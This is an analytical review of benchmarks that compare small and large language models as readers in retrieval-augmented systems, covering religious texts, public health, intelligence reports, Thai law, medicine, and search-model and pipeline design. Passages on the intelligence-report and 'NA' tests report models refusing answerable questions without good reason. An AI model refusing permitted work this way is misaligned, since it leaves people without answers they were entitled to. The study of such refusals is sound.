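*Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Quranic Studies* (Khalila, Nasution and colleagues, 2025) found that a very small model could do better than large ones at looking up facts. The study tested 13 open models on descriptions of 20 of the Qur'an's 114 chapters, taken from a book that explains, for example, why each chapter has its name and what its main message is. People with knowledge of Quranic studies rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how faithful it was to the retrieved text and how well it addressed the question.

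Llama 3.2 3B scored highest on both measures, with 4.62 for faithfulness and 4.86 for relevance. Llama 3 70B scored 4.57 on both, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.24 on both, and Llama 3.2 1B came last with 1.38 on both. Apart from the 3B model, the ranking mostly followed size. Khalila and colleagues credit the 3B model's result to architectural improvements and better initial training.

This is weak evidence. The test appears to have been small, since the averages are all consistent with about 21 questions per model. The models also don't seem to have received equally good passages. The raters recorded what share of the retrieved material was relevant, which should be the same for every model if the search is the same, but it ranged from 0.25 for the 1B model to 0.58 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share was 0.51 for the 3B model and 0.32 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the 3B model may have beaten the 8B model because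 it had better material to work from. The experiment also didn't vary architecture, so it can't show that architecture was the cause.

### Writing an answer without options

Members of the public don't ask multiple-choice questions, so Feldman and colleagues also removed the options from the 760 questions that experts had reviewed. They gave each model up to 15 passages, with a limit of 10,000 tokens, and gpt-oss-120b judged whether each answer met four criteria. The medium and large models had pass rates of about 88% to 97% on completeness and clarity. Gemma 3 1B did much worse.

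The models' main failure was on faithfulness, which required that an answer add no claim or advice missing from the guidance. Even among the larger models, only about half to two-thirds of answers passed, and the best model reached 64%. Faithfulness fell sharply when the right passage came lower in the list of passages. The models seem to have added advice from the passages above it.

These failures are less alarming than they sound, because the grader was given only the passage on which the question was based, so it failed an answer that added correct advice from any of the other 14. Extra advice can still do harm. For example, a parent who asks how long to keep a child at home could be confused by three further recommendations for care workers.

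The free-form results can't show whether smaller models make more factual mistakes, because the grader rated factual consistency unreliably. Its completeness ratings were more reliable, and they suggest that medium-sized models find the main points about as well as large ones.

### Interpreting intelligence reports

The questions in *GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) require more interpretation. The benchmark covers 415 reports from think tanks, governments and humanitarian agencies on subjects such as armed conflict, sanctions and election integrity. A mid-sized Gemma 4 model wrote 5,525 questions and reference answers. To test how well models answer separately from how well they search, the team took 250 questions that human analysts had already rated and gave each model the passages behind the reference answers. GPT-5.4 then scored the models' answers as 1 (broken),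 2 (acceptable but flawed) or 3 (excellent).

| Reader | Average score | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.56 | 5% or less |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 2.55 | 5% or less |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.48 | 1% or less |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.48 | 1% or less |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.30 | 14% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 2.28 | 18% |

The 70B and 24B models scored almost the same. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between them runs from −0.11 to 0.13, which rules out a lead of more than 0.13 points for either model. A difference of 0.13 would mean that one model gave a flawed answer where the other gave an excellent one on about 13 questions in every 100. Some organisations would care about a difference of that size, so the result doesn't prove that the models are equal. But the 70B model is unlikely to lead the 24B one by anything close to its 0.26-point lead over Llama 3.1 8B.

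Frequent refusals seem to depend more on how developers trained a particular model than on its size. Solopova and colleagues conclude that small models refuse far more often than large ones, usually without good reason. This is true of Llama 3.1 8B and of Mistral Nemo, which they also class as small, but Qwen3 8B almost never refused and scored the same as the 32B model in its family.

Refusals may also explain most of the gap in scores. If the grader gave every refusal the minimum score of 1, the answers that Llama 3.1 8B attempted averaged about 2.5 and those of Mistral Nemo about 2.6, close to the scores of the larger models. These averages probably overstate the two models' ability somewhat, since models tend to refuse harder questions. Still, a different prompt or extra tuning might close much of the gap without a larger model.

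The type of question affected answer quality more than the choice among the best models did. Llama 3.3 70B gave flawed or broken answers to 28% of factual questions, 38% of comparison questions, 47% of questions that required an inference and 70% of questions about future risks. The gap between smaller and larger models was widest on the questions that needed the most reasoning. The figure for risk questions is very rough, because they make up only 4% of the benchmark and the sample of 250 would have contained about 11.

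The grading also adds some uncertainty. Three analysts rated the same 100 questions and reference answers and agreed only modestly (average kappa 0.24), largely because they gave most items the top score. GPT-5.4 agreed with the analysts about as well as they agreed with each other. It can probably detect a seriously flawed answer, but the distinction between "excellent" and "acceptable" is partly subjective, and many of the differences in the table depend on it.

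### Applying the law to a case

The gap is much larger in legal cases. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) draws its questions from the decisions of three Thai courts, using difficult cases in which the court applied at least three legal provisions. It compares 33 models on 500 cases. In one test, each model received the exact sections of law on which the court had relied, as they stood on the day of the decision, and had to reach a verdict and explain it.

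Three large models graded the answers from 0 to 10 by the rules that Thai bar examiners use, and each answer's score was the median of the three grades. An answer with the wrong verdict could earn at most 4 points. The table shows how nine of the models did when they were given the court's sections and when they answered from memory alone.

| Model | From memory | With the court's sections |
|---|---|---|
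| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 8.04 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.38 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 3.18 | 6.04 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.35 | 5.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.66 | 5.16 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B (12B active) | 2.05 | 4.29 |
| Typhoon-S 8B | 1.74 | 2.77 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B (3B active) | 1.15 | 2.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.17 | 2.57 |

Claude Fable 5.1, the best model, led Qwen3.8 27B by 4.2 points when both answered from memory, but by only 2.0 when both were given the court's sections of Thai law. Qwen3.8 27B recalled little Thai law but could apply it fairly well once it had the text. With the sections supplied, its lead over Qwen3 8B grew from 2.0 points to 3.5, because the smaller model gained much less from them. All five 8B models in the study scored between 1.9 and 2.8.

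Size explains only part of the difference in scores. Within the Nemotron 3 family, the 120B model scored 1.6 points higher than the 30B one. But Qwen3.8 27B beat that 120B model by 1.75 points with less than a quarter of the total parameters. Qwen3.8 27B is newer, and it uses all 27B parameters for each token, whereas the Nemotron model uses 12B. This comparison can't separate the effect of any better training from the effect of using more parameters per token.

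The 8B models were also at a disadvantage because of their age. They all descend from the same base model, which Alibaba released in 2025, and the study includes no 8B model from a newer generation. Their poor scores are good evidence against using them for Thai legal work but don't show what the best 8B model of late 2026 could do. Working in Thai may also have lowered their scores, although four of the five had extra training in the language.

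A separate experiment suggests that stronger models rely more on the text they receive. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open models either the law that applied at the time of the case or the law as it stands today. Where lawmakers had since repealed a section, today's law contained no text for it. On those cases, the original text raised Muse Glimmer's score by 1.35 points and the scores of four 8B models by 0.45 to 0.70. An 8B model can therefore receive the right passage and still make limited use of it, a milder version of what Pandey found with oracle passages.

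The public health results suggest that an 8B model could usually find the notice period in a statute. Deciding whether a client's dismissal was lawful is much harder. When the prompt included the sections of law the court used, the open models reached the court's verdict in 39% to 79% of their answers, and the closed models in 72% to 92%.

### Documents that fill a gap in knowledge

A result from nuclear fusion research falls between those extremes. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, with and without tools that search for evidence. With the tools, Gemma 4 rose from 34.7 to about 49 out of 100, mainly because it made fewer serious physics errors, while GPT-5.4 rose only from 63.2 to about 64. This narrowed the gap between them from 28.5 points to about 15.

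The remaining gap probably reflects how well the models reason about the evidence, since GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing from having more of it. But the search tools may not have found everything a question needed, so missing evidence could also have lowered Gemma 4's score. The choice of search tool made no clear difference to scores, which differed by 0.9 points (95% interval −3.7 to 5.8).

The 27B model in Thai law fits the same pattern: models that know little about a field gain most from documents, as long as they can use them. A narrower gap between two models is therefore a good reason to add a search system, but it doesn't mean the smaller model has caught up, since in fusion science the smaller model was still 15 points behind.

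### When the passages don't help

The results so far mostly come from tests in which the documents contained the answer. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five models on ten sets of medical questions without that guarantee. They used four methods to search PubMed abstracts, textbooks, Yahoo Answers and an archive of doctors' replies to patients, and gave the models the top five documents.

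The first two columns of figures below give average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice examination questions. The other three columns come from a separate test of 100 research questions answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". The team chose questions for which another model judged that every search method had found enough information to answer. They then added 20 unrelated documents to see how well the models coped. The results in the last two columns use BM25 keyword search.

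| Model | Exams, no documents | Exams, PubMed abstracts | Research, no documents | Research, relevant documents | Research, 20 unrelated documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.7 | 68.6 | 46 | 51 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3 | 79.7 | 41 | 38 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 80.9 | 41 | 58 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4 | 86.9 | 41 | 66 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6 | 84.3 | 38 | 35 | 25 |

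On the examinations, PubMed abstracts lowered the scores of all three small models and left the large models' scores roughly unchanged. The gap between sizes therefore widened, from 3.6 to 6.0 points in the Llama family and from 2.3 to 4.6 points in the Qwen family. In fusion science, by contrast, documents narrowed the gap.

The most likely reason is that the documents seldom contained the answers. An examination question often describes a patient and asks for the best next step, which a research abstract is unlikely to state. Feldman and colleagues searched the guidance their questions came from, but nothing ensured that the collections used here contained the answers. The models also scored 76% to 86% without any documents, so the passages could add little and could easily distract them.

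Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters much more than the choice of search method or collection. The figures support this, but the important difference between models isn't always size. With PubMed abstracts, Qwen2.5 7B scored 11 points higher than Mistral 7B, a model of the same size. That lead is about twice the gain from a tenfold increase in size within either the Llama or the Qwen family.

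The paper's open-ended results don't separate the models. It scores those answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. When given PubMed abstracts, all five models averaged between 13.6 and 14.7 out of 100. The paper describes Mistral 7B as behind the other small models on these questions, but in its table Mistral averaged 14.4, higher than both of them and Qwen2.5 72B (13.9). An answer that gives the same advice as the reference in different words can get a low ROUGE-L score, so differences this small mean very little.

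The test with relevant documents is a better measure of reading, and on that test a model's family mattered more than its size. The documents helped both Llama models a great deal but didn't help either Qwen model. The 70B Llama model scored eight points higher than the 8B one, but the test had only 100 questions, so the difference could be due to chance.

The unrelated documents lowered the scores of all the models, including the large ones, to between 25% and 31%. This seems to contradict *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?*, in which longer and noisier contexts harmed small models more. But random guessing among three options would score about 33%, so the low scores may have a cause other than poor reading. The models may have answered "maybe" too often, or answered in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise.

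Another result in the paper suggests a technical problem. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83% on multiple-choice questions with one worked example in the prompt but 10% with ten, far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The figures for added documents therefore do not reliably show how well models of different sizes handle noise.

Under milder conditions, larger models do seem to have an advantage. In the public health test, most models did best with three or five passages, and only Llama 3.3 70B was still improving at ten. Feldman and colleagues also found that large models depended less on how highly the search ranked the right passage. An organisation that chooses a small model should therefore give it a short list of passages and take more care over their order.

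### How much a larger model's memory helps

A larger model also knows more, which helps when the search fails. *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much it helps. They tested 25 models on 104 multiple-choice radiology questions without a search, with an ordinary search of the reference site Radiopaedia, and with a more elaborate search that collected evidence on each option and summarised it in a report.

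| Model | No documents | Ordinary search | Evidence report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55 | 59 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 70 | 73 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46 | 53 | 62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65 | 66 | 76 |

The report helped all four models and halved the gap between the two Qwen models, but it didn't narrow the gap between the Gemma models any more than ordinary search had. Each score has a standard error of four to five points, so neither pattern is certain. GPT-4o-mini had already done some of the reading by writing up the evidence, so the scores with the report are a poor measure of how well a small model reads raw documents.

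Relevant evidence didn't make up for the difference between Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's o3. A radiologist checked the evidence for all 104 questions and judged it relevant for 48, rejecting evidence with any off-topic or incorrect content. Gemma 3 4B still answered about 21 of those 48 questions incorrectly (20% of all 104), while o3 answered about two incorrectly (2%).

The evidence for the other 56 questions failed the radiologist's test, and the larger models seem to have relied on memory instead. DeepSeek-V3, o3 and Qwen3 235B each answered about three-quarters of these questions correctly, Ministral 8B about two-thirds, and Qwen2.5 0.5B about two-fifths. Some of the evidence was probably still useful, and the models could also guess among the options, so the correct answers can't all be attributed to memory.

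The choice of reader therefore depends partly on the quality of the document collection. If the collection covers nearly every question, as the public health guidance did, a larger model's extra knowledge is unlikely to help. If the search often fails, the larger model will give more correct answers, but the extra ones will come from its training rather than the organisation's documents. That may be acceptable for general radiology, but it is dangerous for a hospital's own protocols, where an answer from general knowledge can sound right but be wrong.

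### Declining when the answer is absent

A safe system should say it can't answer when the documents don't contain the answer. These benchmarks provide very little evidence on whether smaller models are worse at this. Every question in the public health test has an answer in the guidance, as Feldman and colleagues acknowledge. The intelligence-report test supplied the relevant passages, so it mainly measured how often models refused when they should have answered.

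Larger models can be unnecessarily cautious too. Banerjee and colleagues told models to reply "NA" if the context didn't contain the answer. Given retrieved passages, three open models ranging from 30B to several hundred billion parameters refused 21% to 33% of questions that had an answer somewhere in the collection. Many of these refusals may have been correct, because the search often missed some of the passages needed to answer a question. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also records which passages the model received.

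In another part of the Thai legal study, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave each model a search tool and let it decide when to use it. Some of the models that most needed to look up the law or admit that they didn't know it did neither. Qwen3 8B, for example, never searched, and 19% of the sections of law it cited didn't exist. The closed models searched several times per case and invented almost no sections.

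Some small models therefore refuse too much and others too little, and Qwen3 8B's results show that the same model can do well on one test and badly on another. It almost never refused when it was given the right intelligence reports, which helped its score, but a model that rarely refuses may also answer when its documents don't contain the answer. An organisation can easily check this by adding questions that its documents don't answer to its own test and counting how often each model refuses to answer them.

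## Tests of search models and pipeline design

The papers that argue most directly that architecture matters more than size mostly test search models or pipeline design, not the model that writes the answer (the reader). One compares search models and attributes a gain to "architectural efficiency", but that gain came mainly from training. The others change the pipeline around a small reader and show that a good pipeline can help it a great deal, but not that a larger reader is unnecessary.

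### How search models score a passage

For keyword search, BM25 adds up a score for each word *t* that the question *q* shares with the passage *d*:

$$s(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

*f* is the number of times the word appears in the passage, |*d*| is the passage's length, *L* is the average length, and *k*<sub>1</sub> and *b* are constants. IDF is the word's weight, which is higher for words found in fewer passages. With *k*<sub>1</sub> at 1.2, a common setting, one appearance in a passage of average length multiplies this weight by 1 and two appearances multiply it by 1.375. The multiplier never exceeds 2.2, however often the word appears.

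An embedding model first produces a vector for every token, then reduces these to a single vector *e* for the whole text, either by averaging them or by keeping just one. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' vectors:

$$s(q,d)=\frac{e_q\cdot e_d}{\|e_q\|\,\|e_d\|}$$

Researchers often measure search quality with nDCG@10, which rewards a search for putting relevant passages near the top of its first ten results:

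$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{highest possible DCG@10}}$$

In the simplest version, rel<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the passage at rank *i* is relevant and 0 if it isn't. If a question has two relevant passages and the search ranks them first and fourth, DCG@10 is 1 + 0.43. The highest possible value is 1 + 0.63, so nDCG@10 is 0.88, or 88 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. A question whose only relevant passage comes tenth scores 28.9.

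### A 4B search model that beat 7B ones

Abdallah and colleagues tested 14 search methods on BRIGHT, a benchmark of 1,384 questions in 12 tasks covering science, coding and mathematics. The relevant passage often shares few words with the question. For example, a programmer might describe an error and need the documentation for the syntax that caused it.

| Search method | Parameters | nDCG@10 | Questions per second |
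|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none | 14.5 | 54.4 |
| SBERT | 110M | 14.9 | 95.0 |
| Instructor-L | 335M | 14.2 | 59.5 |
| Instructor-XL | 1.5B | 18.9 | 26.2 |
| E5-Mistral | 7B | 17.9 | 5.5 |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 7B | 23.3 | 6.0 |
| RaDeR | 7B | 23.5 | 28.0 |
| ReasonIR | 8B | 24.1 | 35.5 |
| Diver | 4B | 29.4 | 47.3 |

Diver was more accurate than the 7B GTE-Qwen2 and almost eight times as fast. Abdallah and colleagues discuss this under the heading "Architectural efficiency matters more than scale", but they attribute its accuracy to targeted training on questions that require reasoning.

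Diver's history supports the training explanation. Sun, Long and colleagues (2025), in *DIVER*, describe how they made it from an existing model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, without changing its size or basic design. They trained it on about 200,000 medical, general and mathematical examples, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)}+\sum_{d^-}e^{s(q,d^-)}}$$

The loss falls as the relevant passage *d*<sup>+</sup> scores higher than the irrelevant passages *d*<sup>−</sup>. Many of the irrelevant passages were "hard negatives", which share words with the question but don't help to answer it. For a question about growing roses, a hard negative might discuss the Wars of the Roses.

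In their own test, the score rose from 5.6 to 28.9 after this training. The starting score is suspiciously low for a general embedding model, since even BM25 scored 14.5. They may have run the original model with unsuitable settings, so the true gain is probably smaller than 23 points, but it can't be due to a new architecture.

Abdallah and colleagues also suggest that "architectural optimizations" and shorter inputs explain the speed of Diver, RaDeR and ReasonIR. This is doubtful, because ReasonIR is larger than GTE-Qwen2 and still ran six times as fast. A 4B model should be faster than a 7B one, but probably not eight times as fast. They had probably split the slower models across four graphics processors, which then had to wait for one another. GTE-Qwen2 took up 3.5 GB on each processor, about a quarter of what a 7B model needs at 16 bits per parameter, whereas RaDeR took up 13.2 GB,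 nearly the whole model. The timing method may have differed too, because ReasonIR's median and 99th-percentile times are both exactly 37.9 milliseconds, which is implausible for questions of very different lengths.

### How size affects search quality

The table may understate the effect of size because its models also differ in their training. Within the Instructor family, going from 335M to 1.5B parameters raised the score by 4.7 points. More controlled experiments also favour larger search models. *Scaling Laws For Dense Retrieval* (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same human-labelled examples, and the larger ones had lower loss on unseen examples. *ScalingNote* (2024) found a similar trend on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Adding training data helped more at first, but increasing the model's size helped more once data was plentiful.

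A small search model can beat a larger one with less suitable training, but the larger one would probably improve with the same training. Diver's advantage also depends on the length of the documents. On eight tasks that Abdallah and colleagues ran with both short passages and whole web pages, Diver led GTE-Qwen2 by 28.4 to 20.7 on passages but only by 48.2 to 47.5 on whole pages. An organisation that searches long documents might gain little from switching to Diver.

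Specialised training may also make a search model more sensitive to wording. Abdallah and colleagues altered the questions in several ways and retested four models. Replacing words with synonyms cut ReasonIR's score from 24.1 to 18.7, and inserting unrelated words cut it to 19.8. Inserted words cut E5-Mistral's score only from 17.9 to 16.9. The small BGE model's score hardly changed, and GTE-Qwen2's rose by about a point under both changes. Paraphrasing whole questions did less harm than changing individual words. They didn't test Diver, the most accurate model, so it is unclear whether it has the same weakness. ReasonIR was the only specialised model in the comparison, so these results can't establish that specialised training in general causes the sensitivity.

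None of the 14 search methods produced scores that reliably showed when a search had failed. Abdallah and colleagues tested whether the top passage's score predicted whether the first ten passages included a relevant one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, BM25 did best with 0.60 and Diver scored 0.58. A system therefore can't safely use the raw search score to decide when to refuse a question or pass it to a larger reader.

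### A design that keeps one vector per token

Late interaction gives much better evidence that the design of a search model matters. Chaffin and Sourty (2025), in *PyLate*, explain that squeezing a passage into one vector forces the model to discard information, and that it learns what to discard from its training data. This can work badly on unfamiliar subjects or long texts. A late-interaction model instead keeps a vector for every token and scores a passage by

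$$s(q,d)=\sum_{i}\max_{j}\; q_i\cdot d_j$$

The system finds the best match for each token vector *q<sub>i</sub>* in the question among the passage's token vectors *d<sub>j</sub>*, then adds up the scores of these matches. A passage can therefore score well when one sentence answers the question, even if the rest is about something else.

Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt (2026), in *SmallReason-ColBERT*, trained a late-interaction model with 32 million parameters. It scored 21.4 on BRIGHT, compared with 17.9 for E5-Mistral 7B and 24.4 for ReasonIR 8B. Much of its training data came from the ReasonIR project, so training explains less of this result than it does of Diver's. The last step added a 129-parameter layer that weights the question's tokens by importance. This raised the average score by 1.8 points, though more than half of the gain came from one coding task.

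The comparison still isn't fully controlled, because it doesn't include a single-vector model of the same size trained on the same data. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The 32M model beat ReasonIR 45.0 to 31.4 on earth science but scored only 3.7 on finding mathematical theorems, where ReasonIR scored 27.2.

This design uses fewer parameters but more storage. At 128 numbers per token, a 100-token passage takes 12,800 numbers to store, while a single vector for the whole passage might take 1,024. *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) notes the same drawback for a newer model of this kind. Chaffin and Sourty cite a method that halves the index by merging similar token vectors, without losing accuracy.

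### Adding other models to the search

A larger model can also improve a search by rewriting the question. BRIGHT includes versions of its questions in which GPT-4 and other models reason about what a useful passage would contain. With GPT-4's versions, BM25's score rose from 14.5 to 27.0, passing GTE-Qwen2's, which rose from 23.3 to 26.2. Diver's score rose from 29.4 to 32.3. Rewriting helped most on science questions and lowered scores on two sets of mathematics and coding problems, whose questions were already precise.

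Abdallah and colleagues count only 13.8 milliseconds of extra time for BM25, but they used questions GPT-4 had rewritten in advance. In real use, a model would have to write several hundred tokens before each search, which usually takes seconds.

Search results depend on how well the questions are rewritten, but a small model can do this well with the right training. Questions rewritten by GritLM, a 7B general model, raised the average score across the 14 methods by only 0.3 points, compared with 4.8 for Llama 3 70B and 6.1 for GPT-4. But Sun and colleagues report that TongSearch-QR, a 7B model trained to rewrite questions, scored 27.9 with BM25, slightly better than GPT-4's 26.5 in the same comparison.

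Combining keyword and embedding search takes less computation, but the results are mixed. On the original questions, adding BM25, a keyword search method, raised the scores of weaker embedding models by up to about 5 points but lowered ReasonIR's from 24.1 to 21.2. When Sun and colleagues used rewritten questions, it raised ReasonIR's score from 32.6 to 35.7, probably because rewriting makes keyword search much better.

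Each step of their full pipeline raised the score. Diver scored 28.9 alone, 33.9 after a 14B model rewrote the questions, and 37.2 with BM25 added. A 32B model then rated how helpful each of the top 100 passages was, which raised the score to 41.6. The total improvement is large, but it requires running two mid-sized models for every question. It is also only an improvement in ranking, since neither BRIGHT study gave the passages to a reader model and scored its answers.

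### Four pipelines for financial questions

Liu and colleagues scored the answers from their four pipelines, which were built around Llama 3.1 8B. They used FinQA, which has single questions about company reports, and ConvFinQA, which has conversations about them. The baseline put the whole report excerpt in the prompt. RAG split the excerpt into sentences and table rows and supplied the 12 closest to the question. "Structured memory" stored each table value with its label and year, and supplied the best matches. "Free-form memory" supplied the excerpt together with earlier material stored as ordinary text.

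| Pipeline | FinQA, exact (%) | ConvFinQA, exact (%) | ConvFinQA, within tolerance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole excerpt | 31.9 | 42.0 | 48.5 |
| RAG | 25.6 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| Structured memory | 35.4 | 38.2 | 46.6 |
| Free-form memory | 23.6 | 36.2 | 43.2 |

Structured memory did best on single questions, but RAG did best in conversation. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how clearly a question identifies the number it needs. "What was the operating margin in 2021?" matches one labelled value, while "what about the following year?" matches many. When the question is unclear, structured memory is more likely to select the wrong figure and carry the mistake into later turns. The scores fit this explanation, since the two pipelines were almost level on the first turn of a conversation (66.8% for RAG and 65.6% for structured memory), but RAG led by 56.5% to 48.7% on the second.

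Some of the smaller differences are less certain. On FinQA's 492 questions, structured memory's 3.5-point lead over the whole excerpt could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues say that RAG's confidence interval on ConvFinQA is separate from all the others, but RAG's interval (50.2% to 55.3%) overlaps with the whole excerpt's (45.9% to 51.0%). Free-form memory also had an unfair disadvantage, because it kept material from every conversation in one shared store and could retrieve figures from another company's report.

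Supplying the whole excerpt worked better than RAG on FinQA because the excerpts averaged only about 4,000 characters in the prompt and already contained the necessary figures. Searching within such an excerpt saves computation, but it can remove evidence and cannot add any. When documents are short, supplying them in full is worth trying before building a search system.

Liu and colleagues argue that the same pipelines would do best with larger models, because the reversal comes from the structure of the questions. This is plausible, but they tested only one model and acknowledge that even other models with 7B to 13B parameters might behave differently. A larger reader model might be better at working out what "the following year" refers to, which would reduce the disadvantage of structured memory in conversation. It might also make better use of the whole excerpt and narrow the differences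 between pipelines.

### Scholarly questions with 3B and 8B readers

*Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* tests two sizes of reader model, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, but both are small. Its pipeline first classifies each request, then searches a collection of 165,000 papers or queries a database of authors and publications. The researchers conclude that search and model size complement each other and that neither can simply replace the other.

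On 108 questions that required several papers, a grading model rated answers from 1 to 5 for organisation, coverage and relevance. Adding retrieved passages lowered the average from 4.19 to 3.72 for the 3B model and from 4.32 to 4.04 for the 8B model. The long prompts therefore seem to have hurt the smaller model more. After fine-tuning, the 3B model averaged 4.00 with passages, close to the untuned 8B model's 4.04.

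These ratings don't directly measure whether an answer is correct, so a fluent answer from memory could score well even if wrong. Neither model gave any correct citations without passages. With them, the 8B model scored 24.9% and the 3B model 17.7% on a combined measure of correct and missing citations. The drop in ratings is therefore a poor reason to skip the search.

A second test, on biomedical questions with "yes", "no" or "maybe" answers, gives clearer evidence about the effect of model size. Without documents, the two models scored almost the same, with 64.8% for the 8B model and 64.4% for the 3B model. When both received passages from the right paper, the 8B model answered 75.6% correctly and the 3B model 62.4%. The two conditions appear to use different sets of questions, so comparing a model's two scores wouldn't show how much the passages helped it. But the 13-point gap with passages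 strongly suggests that the larger model was better at reading them.

When the pipeline searched its own collection, which was mostly physics and computer science, the scores fell to 45.9% for the 8B model and 49.1% for the 3B model. Using the larger model did not make up for searching the wrong documents.

### A 9B model ahead of a 31B model on one codebase

The IPPL study seems to provide the strongest evidence for using a small model as the reader, because Nobile and colleagues gave seven models the same search system. Qwen3.5 9B scored 0.795 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.710. With 100 questions, and treating the scores as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from the 9B model being about 2 points behind to 19 points ahead. The 9B model may well be better at this task, but the test is too small to establish that.

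The questions also suited the pipeline. Forty-one of the 100 were about where something was in the code, what a file was for or what a class did. For many of these, the reader mainly had to find and repeat an explanation that the 14B and 32B models had written in advance. The seven readers averaged 0.78 on questions about locating code but only 0.37 on questions about building and installing it. There were too few questions of each type to compare individual models reliably.

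GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and GPT-5.5 graded the answers. Neither was among the readers, so the grader couldn't favour its own answers, but it could still favour a particular style. Nobile and colleagues suggest that larger models tend to give broader answers and lose marks for irrelevant detail. If so, the ranking might partly reflect how closely each model's style matched the short reference answers, and asking for brief answers might help the larger models. The researchers didn't check the grades against human judgments, which would be fairly easy with only 100 questions.

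### What a better pipeline can replace

Nobile and colleagues also ran three of the models in Claude Code, where the model had to explore the files itself.

| Reader | Claude Code | Prepared pipeline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.520 | 0.720 | 0.200 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.560 | 0.665 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.665 | 0.675 | 0.010 |

The prepared pipeline helped both the 7B and 32B models. The 7B model gained about twice as much, but the uncertainty is large enough that the two gains could be equal. Gemma 4 12B gained almost nothing, probably because it was already better at exploring the files. Preparation therefore seems to make up for weak search skills, and a capable newer model may need it less.

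Part of the gain may also come from the test setup. The instructions for Claude Code were to answer all 100 questions in one run, and the Qwen2.5 models had room for only 32,000 tokens. Material from earlier questions could have left too little room for what the models needed for later ones.

Having a larger model write explanations in advance makes sense for a stable collection that many people consult, but the larger model has to update the explanations whenever the documents change.

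The biomedical test suggests that preparation and search are less able to make up for weak reading. The two models performed about equally without documents, but very differently when given the right ones. Small models similarly fell behind on Thai court cases even when given the relevant law. Larger models also do worse when the search is poor, as Wang and colleagues found with a 27B model and the fictional company's documents.

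An organisation should therefore usually improve its pipeline before buying hardware for a larger reader, since most of the improvement will carry over if it later changes readers. It should then test a larger model on the same passages, using its own questions. If the larger model does no better, the small one is enough for that work.

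## Examination questions without documents, and models trained for one field

Some organisations want a model that answers from what it has learned, without searching documents. On medical examination questions answered this way, larger models usually score higher, although the gap between two small models can be wider than the gap between a small model and a large one. Training a small model for one field raises its score, sometimes to the level of a large general model. In most trials that report this, however, the large model received no such training, and the test closely resembled the small model's training examples.

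### Smaller and larger models from the same developer

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 14 models 3,076 questions from four medical datasets. MedQA comes from the US licensing examination, MedMCQA from Indian entrance examinations, and MedBullets from practice cases for doctors preparing for US exams. PubMedQA asks for a "yes", "no" or "maybe" about a published study. The researchers paired a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers, and the larger models scored 8.7 points higher on average. Two of the larger models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, are closed, and their developers haven't published their sizes. The average lead was 7.2 points when open models from the same developers replaced these two.

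The table shows the lead in each pair on the three examination sets, leaving out PubMedQA. The last column comes from a second test, in which the models saw no answer choices.

| Smaller model | Larger model | Lead with choices (points) | Lead without choices (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (21B) | GPT-5.6 Luna (undisclosed) | 12.4 | 16.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b (21B) | gpt-oss-120b (117B) | 6.6 | 6.9 |
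| Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.7 Plus (undisclosed) | 6.3 | 14.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 1.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Ministral 8B | Mistral Large 3 (675B) | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B | 7.3 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (284B) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (1,600B) | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The averages mix very different comparisons. DeepSeek's smaller model, with 284B parameters, is more than ten times the size of MedGemma's larger one, with 27B. Only the Llama and Mistral pairs compare a small model with a large one of known size. The Llama models are nine months and a generation apart, so the gap between their scores partly reflects better training. Without that pair, the 7.2-point average falls to 4.9. Mistral released both of its models in the same month, which makes that pair the best guide to the effect of size. Its larger model led by 10.4 points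 over all four sets.

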